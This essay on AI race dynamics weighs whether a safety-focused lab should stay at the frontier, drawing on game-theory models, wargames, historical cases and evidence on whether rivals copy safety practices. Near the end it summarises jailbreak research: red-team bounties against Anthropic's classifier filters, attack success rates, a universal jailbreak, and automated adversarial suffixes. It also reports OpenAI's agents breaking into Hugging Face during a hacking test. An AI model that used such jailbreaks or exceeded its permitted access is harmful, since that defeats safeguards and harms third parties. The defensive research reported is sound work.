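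The size of the catastrophe, D, does not affect this choice, because it appears in both payoffs and cancels. Going first becomes attractive once V exceeds I/π, which is 12.5 here, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, or 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling D to 200 leaves the lower limit at 12.5 but raises the upper one to 62.5. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that holds its fire survives, so a more destructive war makes both sides more reluctant to start it.

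He also expects a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, to do little by itself to slow the race, because it would raise everyone's estimate of D, which cancels out. This reasoning seems too quick, because a disaster could also show that making AI safe is harder than people had thought. If both players lowered π from 0.8 to 0.3, going first would be attractive only if V exceeded about 33, so neither would deploy at V = 25.

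Tan proposes a penalty that only the player who deploys pays. Developers would put money into escrow or a catastrophe bond before deploying and forfeit it if they deployed without independent safety certification. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached 62.5, and a penalty of twice D would make each player wait just as long. Nobody could put up that much when D is global ruin, as Tan concedes, but smaller sums help. In the example, a penalty of 50 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 25. His formula applies the penalty only when the system goes wrong, while the scheme he describes would take the money for any uncertified deployment, so the same sum would deter more. Guaranteeing the second player a share of the prize would also work, and in this example the share would have to be 40 percent.

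The most uncomfortable result for a safety-focused lab concerns players who think they are more careful than their rivals. If a lab puts its own π at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75, letting the rival go first means accepting an extra 5 points of risk. With D at 100, this "saviour premium" is worth 5, and it lowers the value above which the lab wants to deploy from 12.5 to 6.25. After a warning shot that doubled D, the lab would want to deploy at any positive value. Tan names Amodei as an example of this reasoning, along with Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

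The lab might be right that it is the safer developer, and if somebody is certain to deploy now, the safer developer should do it. But two labs can each believe they are the safer one, and they can't both be right. Even the lab that is right will deploy after less safety research than if both had waited.

Tan's result also depends on the second player getting almost nothing. That isn't true of today's market, where several companies sell models of similar strength, but he is describing a later system that would give its owner lasting dominance. He also assumes that the rival will deploy if the lab doesn't. He contrasts his paper with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who examine the choice before the race begins and find that restraint on both sides can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

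### People in the leader's seat

Equations can't show whether people would use a lead for safety. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which teams play governments and technology companies during the development of extremely powerful AI. Three of its authors ran the sessions between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours of play.

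Two of the four teams usually play the United States and China, and the other two play companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn, every team commits to its actions before seeing the others' choices, and it can keep some of its actions secret. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll adjusted for earlier safety research decides whether the system is safe.

The players were far from a random sample. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Groups from AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities played most of the others. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety.

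Even so, no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Teams playing companies pressed governments to take safety seriously but put most of their own research into capabilities and rushed to add safety work near the end. These games give little support to the idea that a careful leader will hold back at the decisive moment.

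Many games ended with more than one team reaching the most advanced AI on the final turn, so each had to roll for safety, and one bad roll was enough to spoil the outcome. In quite a few, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, and a few games reached nuclear war. Agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one party usually broke them. The better endings came from coordination between governments and from agreed pauses before the final stage, which gave teams time to check that their systems were safe.

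Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote the analysis, and they acknowledge that this could have shaped the stories that emerged. They filled in their report form for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules may also have encouraged haste, since teams had to meet victory conditions before play stopped, while a real company has to live with the consequences of its choice. But a player who gives up a win loses nothing outside the room, whereas a chief executive who delays a model may lose billions of dollars, so real leaders could easily be less patient than these players.

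### Whether one lab's stop spreads

Most of these models don't let a safety-focused lab change what its rivals want, which is what such a lab most hopes to do. Teams respond to one another's safety levels, but the enmity between them, the size of the prize and the harm a disaster would do are fixed. In Tan's game, the rival's willingness to deploy is fixed too. If a careful lab can change these things by building trust or getting a law passed, the models understate its value. They also understate the harm it does if its racing makes others race harder.

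*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on national strategy, argues that racing is not in a country's own interest because it makes opponents more likely to race. Supporters of racing, by contrast, often describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

An experiment with human players is consistent with the idea that rivals react to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but the player who chose it accumulated risk, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players tended to stick with their early choices, and they also responded to their opponent's choices and to the fear of falling behind.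 Attitudes to risk alone didn't explain unsafe choices.

A visibly careful opponent might therefore encourage care, while one who pulls ahead might encourage carelessness. But the danger was private, as in the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), whereas an AI catastrophe would fall on everyone. This difference matters because Tan's cancellation works only when the loss is shared.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Racing to Ruin* whether one firm's decision to stop will lead its rival to stop. In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' earnings, but once both have stopped, they keep their profits and face no further risk.

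In the model, if another month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 3 percent and carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, the firm continues even if its rival has stopped. Once the monthly risk matches the 3 percent gain, it prefers to stop as long as its rival stops too. If each firm sees immediately what the other does, both stop at that point, because each knows the other will see it stop and do the same. The model therefore suggests that a lab can lead by example, but only in the later, more dangerous stage, because before then its rival would continue anyway.

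The model also partly supports the view that a lab should never have entered the race. A rival's progress can increase a firm's gain from pushing further, so a firm whose only competitor drops out early has, if anything, less reason to continue. A firm with no rival may stop earlier than two firms that race. Leaving helps less if a third developer is close behind and takes the departing lab's place.

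Stopping before disaster depends on fast information and trust. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. Each firm may also suspect that the other isn't sensible and will never stop under any circumstances. When that suspicion is strong and news is delayed, every equilibrium in the version Fudenberg and Koh study ends in disaster. With moderate trust, firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

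At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such an agreement would be hard to enforce. If both meant what they said, their companies were already closer to a coordination problem than to a prisoner's dilemma.

Better monitoring could help address Amodei's worry, and evaluators embedded in each company could provide some of it. But if trust is only moderate, faster detection can at first make each firm less willing to stop first, because it loses less by waiting to confirm that the other has stopped. A partial monitoring system could therefore be worse than none if detection is not yet fast enough to make stopping self-sustaining.

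## Earlier cases of staying inside to keep influence

Race models treat each developer as a single player that carries out whatever it decides, but real institutions contain people who disagree. Cautious people have often stayed inside a dangerous project, hoping to affect it later. That hope was justified only if a place at the technical frontier gave them influence when a decision came. OpenAI is the closest precedent, since its founders made much the same argument before Anthropic existed.

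### OpenAI's Charter

In 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by opponents of OpenAI's later restructuring, reprints the message. The two men founded OpenAI with others that year and later fell out over who would control it. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had at first wanted total control and had promised to reduce it over time. Altman didn't believe the promise because, in his experience, leaders rarely give up power over a successful company (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

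In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that to be effective it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also feared a late race towards AGI with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. The Charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

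OpenAI's promise to assist a value-aligned rival looks like the remedy that Adner and Levinthal recommend for firms that can't let go of projects, which is to set a condition for stopping before anyone has much to lose. But OpenAI didn't name anyone to estimate a rival's chances or judge whether it was value-aligned, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". The promise also applied only to a rival that was ahead, so when two labs are level, each can think the other should be the one to assist. Saunders, who worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, thought the clause was mostly unrealistic.

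OpenAI has never used the clause in its Charter that promises to step aside for another AGI project. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, noticed that the new principles the company published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside for anyone. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This could include a joint pause, which the old clause did not cover, but Altman doesn't say what would trigger this or promise to stop competing. He also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, but he didn't mention the clause. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the clause still applies.

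### The board's power to dismiss

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, but it got no seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. The directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking the investors. They did so in November 2023, alleging that he "was not consistently candid" with them.

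The complaints were largely about information. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about that release (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies, has four children with him, and testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, so her account needs some caution. But the witnesses describe the same weakness, that directors who were supposed to judge a frontier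 lab's decisions relied on the chief executive to tell them what those decisions were.

Altman's dismissal from OpenAI lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares at an $86 billion company valuation. Murati distrusted Altman but wanted him to remain chief executive, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who pressed for Altman's removal, later testified that he had thought about it for at least a year and hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

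During those days the board also approached Dario Amodei of Anthropic about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, and he declined both, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger*. Sutskever testified that Anthropic was excited about a merger but raised practical obstacles, and that the other directors were much more supportive than he was. Toner publicly disputed his account, Marketing AI Institute reports. Whoever initiated it, the proposed merger with a safety-focused rival was the closest OpenAI has come to assisting another project. The board's approach is also decent evidence for staying at the frontier, since the board is unlikely to have offered OpenAI to a company that couldn't run it.

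A defender of the frontier strategy can say that the directors used their power badly. They gave the staff almost no explanation and had no successor the staff would accept. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's investigation, the dismissal also resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. On that account, nobody has yet tried to use the board's power to stop a dangerous model.

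The board's weakness seems to have come from more than poor preparation. OpenAI had reached the frontier with Microsoft's money and with employees whom any rival would hire, and Microsoft and the employees could leave if they disliked what the board did. The New York Times reported that when executives warned Toner that the company might collapse, she replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Her reply fits the Charter, in which OpenAI said its main duty was to humanity, but few others at OpenAI were willing to accept a collapse. A board that stopped a profitable model over a risk nobody could yet see might meet the same resistance, unless it had first persuaded the company's investors and employees.

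### Safety staff and the restructuring

Safety staff had less power, but they did use their influence to change internal policy once. In late 2023 OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels up to "Critical", meaning a possible danger to humanity as a whole. Saunders writes that the first draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be at that level, and that a senior executive asked whether it might ever want to. He and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release models at the top two levels unless OpenAI could first reduce the risk, and the company adopted it. The chief executive still decided whether the risk was low enough and could override the internal advisory group.

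In July 2023 OpenAI had also promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to Superalignment, a new team that would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Its two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Saunders had already resigned, and he describes exit agreements under which departing employees could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. These terms could have silenced people who had stayed for years to gain influence. OpenAI withdrew the terms after they became public.

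Investors had far more leverage. In late 2024 they provided $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more ordinary company. In October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must consider interests beyond those of shareholders but decide how to weigh them. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about a quarter of the shares and can still appoint and replace the company's directors, so the board formally keeps its power. In December 2025 the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed an investment of $41 billion.

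OpenAI's first mission statements described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to a review of its yearly filings by Fortune (2026). The Conversation noted that the filing for 2024 no longer contained the word "safely". In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit over the change of structure (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The attorneys general did more to limit the restructuring than any insider. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Former employees had added to the pressure by signing the open letter against the plan.

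### DeepMind's search for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to keep their influence by contract. When Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, they obtained a promise of an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. Google never publicly named the board's members. The founders later sought a separate legal structure for DeepMind because they thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had rejected the plan after years of talks.

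DeepMind was probably the strongest AI laboratory in the world for part of that period, which should have made its requests hard for Google to refuse. But it depended on Google for money and computing power, and Google already owned everything it produced. The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, and they accepted a promise they couldn't enforce. In the strategy's favour, co-founder Demis Hassabis now leads Google's main AI research. He has said he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he has a large say in one of the companies that would have to agree. But his influence now depends on Google's confidence in him, and no outside body of the kind he once sought protects it.

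### The atomic scientists, 1945 and 1949

Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 American intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Joseph Rotblat left the project that winter. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work went on after Germany surrendered in May 1945, even though the reason for racing had disappeared. Saunders concludes that anyone who races should write down in advance the conditions for stopping and keep checking whether the rival is really close.

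In June 1945 the physicist James Franck and several colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited land before using it on Japan. In their report they warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race. They had enough standing to get the report to the War Department, but the government consulted a different panel, made up of Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. These four, who were closer to the centre of the project, answered that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. In July, Leo Szilard and dozens of other scientists petitioned President Truman to publish the terms of surrender and give Japan a chance to accept them before using the bomb. The petition never reached him, and General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, looked for evidence of unlawful behaviour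 by Szilard.

The Manhattan Project scientists had more success after the war, but by then the United States had already bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many of them campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, and Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. They were persuasive partly because they had built the weapon, which is perhaps the strongest argument in this case for staying inside.

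Historians disagree about what the scientists could have changed in 1945. Gar Alperovitz argued that the bomb wasn't needed to end the war and that American leaders used it largely to impress the Soviet Union. Defenders of Truman hold that it prevented an invasion with very heavy casualties. Barton Bernstein argued that officials had long assumed they would use the weapon and never seriously looked for ways to avoid it. If he is right, the physicists were waiting to influence a decision that officials never seriously considered. A lab that stays at the frontier to act at a decisive moment could likewise face many small choices and no single point at which anyone asks for its advice.

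In 1949 scientists had a formal say. After the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to start a crash programme for the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it. Six wrote that it might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. A majority of the commissioners agreed with the committee. But Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead, after his advisers told him that the Soviet Union could build the weapon too.

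Oppenheimer's standing as leader of the wartime laboratory got the advice against the hydrogen bomb heard at the highest level and won over the Atomic Energy Commission, but it could not outweigh fear of the Soviet Union. It didn't protect him either. When the government took away his security clearance in 1954, his opposition to the bomb was among the charges. By then his own view had changed. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found a workable design in 1951, which Oppenheimer later called so "technically sweet" that one could no longer argue about whether to build it.

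People still dispute whether the committee's advice was good. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited, because its atomic arsenal was large and it could have caught up after a Soviet test. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. York's argument doesn't depend on Stalin showing restraint, only on the American lead being large enough for the United States to wait. The race models also suggest that how cautious a leader can be depends on the size of its lead.

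### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the evidence but promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable science showed a danger to health. It studied substitutes in the late 1970s, then cut back the work around 1980 as new rules came to seem less likely.

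In September 1986 DuPont backed international limits on CFCs, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century. Early in 1988 three senators reminded the company of its old promise to stop making CFCs if the evidence justified it. Its chairman replied on 4 March that the evidence didn't yet do so. Later that month an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

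This is the most encouraging of the cases. A leading company kept a promise to stop, and because it knew the chemistry, governments and other producers gave weight to its view that substitutes were feasible within several years. A small firm or an outside critic could not have divided the industry in the same way.

But DuPont had spent a decade resisting limits on CFCs, so it is a poor example of a cautious company staying in a business to make it safer. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that a ban suited the company. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with poor profits, and rules would create a market for patented substitutes in which DuPont had an advantage. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave more weight to science and diplomacy in *Ozone Diplomacy*, and also described American producers' fear that the United States would restrict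 them alone. These explanations are compatible, and all of them depend on outside pressure. DuPont kept its pledge thirteen years after making it, and by then a treaty bound its competitors too. CFCs also brought in only about 2 percent of the company's sales, while Anthropic sells almost nothing except frontier models.

### What five cases can support

If DuPont counts as a success for the inside strategy and the other four cases as failures, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about half a percent to 72 percent, even if the five are a random sample of all such attempts. The sample is far from random. People remember public defeats, such as those over the hydrogen bomb and Altman's dismissal, but a cautious engineer who quietly gets a dangerous product delayed leaves little for historians to find. This probably makes the inside strategy look worse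 than it is. Successes can also mislead, since a company that does the right thing after its rivals face the same rules may claim credit for a decision that governments forced on it.

The cases also mix two kinds of insider. Franck, Szilard and OpenAI's safety staff were cautious people in institutions that others ran. Anthropic's founders run their own company, so no superior can block their warnings, as a general held back Szilard's petition. But they still need investors, employees and computing power. The same dependence defeated OpenAI's directors and weakened DeepMind's founders. OpenAI is therefore the better guide to Anthropic's position, though Anthropic has a different governance structure and its leaders have seen what happened at OpenAI in 2023.

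The hardest part of judging these cases is comparing the people who stayed with those who left. Rotblat, who left, had no effect on the use of the bomb, but neither did the signers of Szilard's petition, who stayed. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons and shared a Nobel Peace Prize with them. Saunders helped strengthen OpenAI's rules from inside but could criticise the company freely only after he left. Anthropic's founders don't fit neatly into either group, because they left OpenAI but built another frontier lab. Less than three years later, OpenAI's board asked one of them to take over. To tell whether leaving or staying at the frontier led to that offer, one would need to know how much influence they would have had if they had left and never trained a large model.

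## Whether rivals copy a frontier lab's safety practices

AI companies can easily ignore a safety practice proposed by someone who doesn't build frontier models. Amodei's "race to the top" theory predicts that they will pay more attention to a competitor. When a frontier lab adopts a practice and stays competitive, it shows rivals that they could do the same. Job candidates, customers and journalists then ask the rivals why they haven't, until adopting the practice is easier than explaining why not.

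The main evidence that competition for hires leads rivals to copy safety practices is Amodei's testimony that companies take more interest in a practice after recruits they lost to Anthropic cite it. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. But he names no practice, company or date, and his account supports his own strategy. A company can also become interested in a practice without adopting it.

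Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good cultural fit. Rivals would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. They might improve anyway, but could drop the practice after noticing that people still accept their offers.

Recruiting pressure should also work better for cheap practices than for expensive ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival loses 30 recruits a year over a missing practice and spends $1 million replacing each. Matching the practice is then worth up to $30 million a year, which would pay for writing a risk policy or giving a few outside evaluators desks and laptops, but not for a delay that costs $1 billion in sales.

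### Policies that tie safeguards to capabilities

The longest record on this question concerns policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published on 19 September 2023. Under such a policy, a developer states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and promises not to go further without matching protections. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

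The idea for Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* came from outside the company. The policy credited a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, were developing, along with emerging government policy. A week later the group published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which called for outsiders to be able to verify that a developer was keeping its commitments and warned against rushed or opaque changes to them.

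OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar policies, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty had published one by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

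This order fits Amodei's account, but governments were pushing in the same direction. Britain asked leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The companies at Seoul promised to publish policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and others did so shortly before it. Pressure from recruits would not explain why so many policies appeared just before a diplomatic deadline. The twelve also include the Korean internet company Naver and the Emirati company G42, which probably compete with Anthropic for few recruits.

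OpenAI is more likely to have copied Anthropic, since it published its safety framework only three months later and the two companies recruit from the same pool. But by Saunders's account, safety staff inside OpenAI were also pressing for firm commitments. Anthropic's example may have helped them succeed, though public evidence doesn't establish how much.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not done so, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China.

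### Exceptions spread too

Anthropic weakened parts of its policy while others were still writing theirs. In 2023 it promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, or tiers of protection, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that it had not fully kept the promise. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level, but that policy lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" the original had promised.

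In its 2023 policy, Anthropic expected to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless scaling was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the October 2024 revision, Anthropic might lower its own protections if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, while acknowledging the overall risk and urging the American government to act.

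Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In April OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

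All three companies adopted some form of this exception within six months, Anthropic first. They may have reached it independently, because one company's restraint achieves little if a rival releases the same dangerous ability. But the exceptions reinforce one another, since a single careless release could give all three a reason to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the careless developer sets only a low standard. The exception also saves companies money, so it can spread without pressure from recruits. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and loosened its promise to pause.

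### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators give a cleaner test because Anthropic made a specific commitment and its closest rival responded at once. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing, "employee-like" access to check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared the team to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman called the plan a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

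Anthropic began a month later, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for a team from METR. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work under separate agreements. The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with the two OpenAI pilots whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
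|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people; Amodei promised ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
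| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce's staff take no payment from OpenAI and will give their unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR's work at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in one training run, the company's largest so far using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

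Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

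Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but noticed that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the first task on Amodei's list. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired thought the company was backing away from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators and called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise". The three have a grievance, but they saw some of the dealings with evaluators firsthand.

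Anthropic's own terms improved under pressure. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic then became more open in its talks. The day before the announcement, METR had published proposals that included private interviews with staff. Other evaluators at Anthropic get weaker terms than METR. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, works on a narrow question and needs approval to publish.

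It is hard to say how far OpenAI was copying Anthropic, because it already had other reasons to let in outside assessors. In July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit then spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. By November OpenAI had also signed the White House accord, which it cited as a reason for the programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company the week it announced the assessors.

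Even so, Altman answered Amodei's proposal the day it appeared, in much the same words. OpenAI probably wanted outside assessors because of the incident, but critics then judged it by the standard Anthropic's pledge had set. That is how the race to the top should work. By early December the result was four pilots and an intention to give Transluce broader access in 2027, but not the access Altman had promised.

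### A filter against jailbreaks

Technical work is a fairer test than policy of the case for staying at the frontier, because a safety method may depend on having a frontier model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic describe their work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering forbidden questions.

They first wrote plain-language rules about which requests were harmful, such as help making chemical weapons, and which were harmless, such as ordinary chemistry questions. They had a language model write many example conversations of both kinds, then translated some and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks. They used these examples to train two filters. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model produces it and can stop it midway.

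The team then invited people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype filters. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was still too expensive to run.

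A revised version of the filters came closer. In an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86 percent worked on the unprotected model and 4.4 percent on the protected one. The filters increased refusals of Anthropic's real user traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and they increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. Anthropic then opened a public demonstration, in which one participant found a universal jailbreak.

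Building such filters didn't require a frontier lab. Meta had released Llama Guard, an open model that classifies prompts and answers, in 2023. But an outside team would have struggled to measure the burden of the filters on a popular commercial assistant, as Anthropic did. Rivals need that figure to decide whether a practice is too burdensome to adopt, so Anthropic's measurement is good evidence for the first step of Amodei's mechanism. A lab somewhat behind the frontier could also have measured it, provided that it had many users and a model worth protecting.

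OpenAI introduced a monitor for questions about biological and chemical threats in April 2025, with its models o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic put similar filters on Claude Opus 4 in May. In July, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a two-stage system, in which a fast filter picks out relevant conversations and a slower reasoning model judges them. OpenAI's April monitor came after Anthropic had published results on its filters but before Anthropic fully launched them. OpenAI's own tests had also shown that its models were becoming more useful for biological work. The two companies now use a broadly similar design, but the dates fit independent development about as well as they fit imitation.

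### Practices that started elsewhere

A lab's frontier position adds little if safety practices from outside the frontier labs spread just as well. Some have spread widely. In July 2023 Andy Zou, J. Zico Kolter and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and two other research centres described an automated way of finding strings of characters that make a model ignore its safety training. Many strings found on small open models also worked on OpenAI's and Google's commercial systems, though rarely on Claude. The attack became a common test in research on jailbreak defences. The team needed only customer access to frontier models.

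Evaluators also helped establish outside testing before release. METR had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on informal procedures, as *Clarifying METR's auditing role* recounts, but it didn't yet have the formal arrangements it wanted. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body with no model of its own, signed testing agreements with both companies on the same day.

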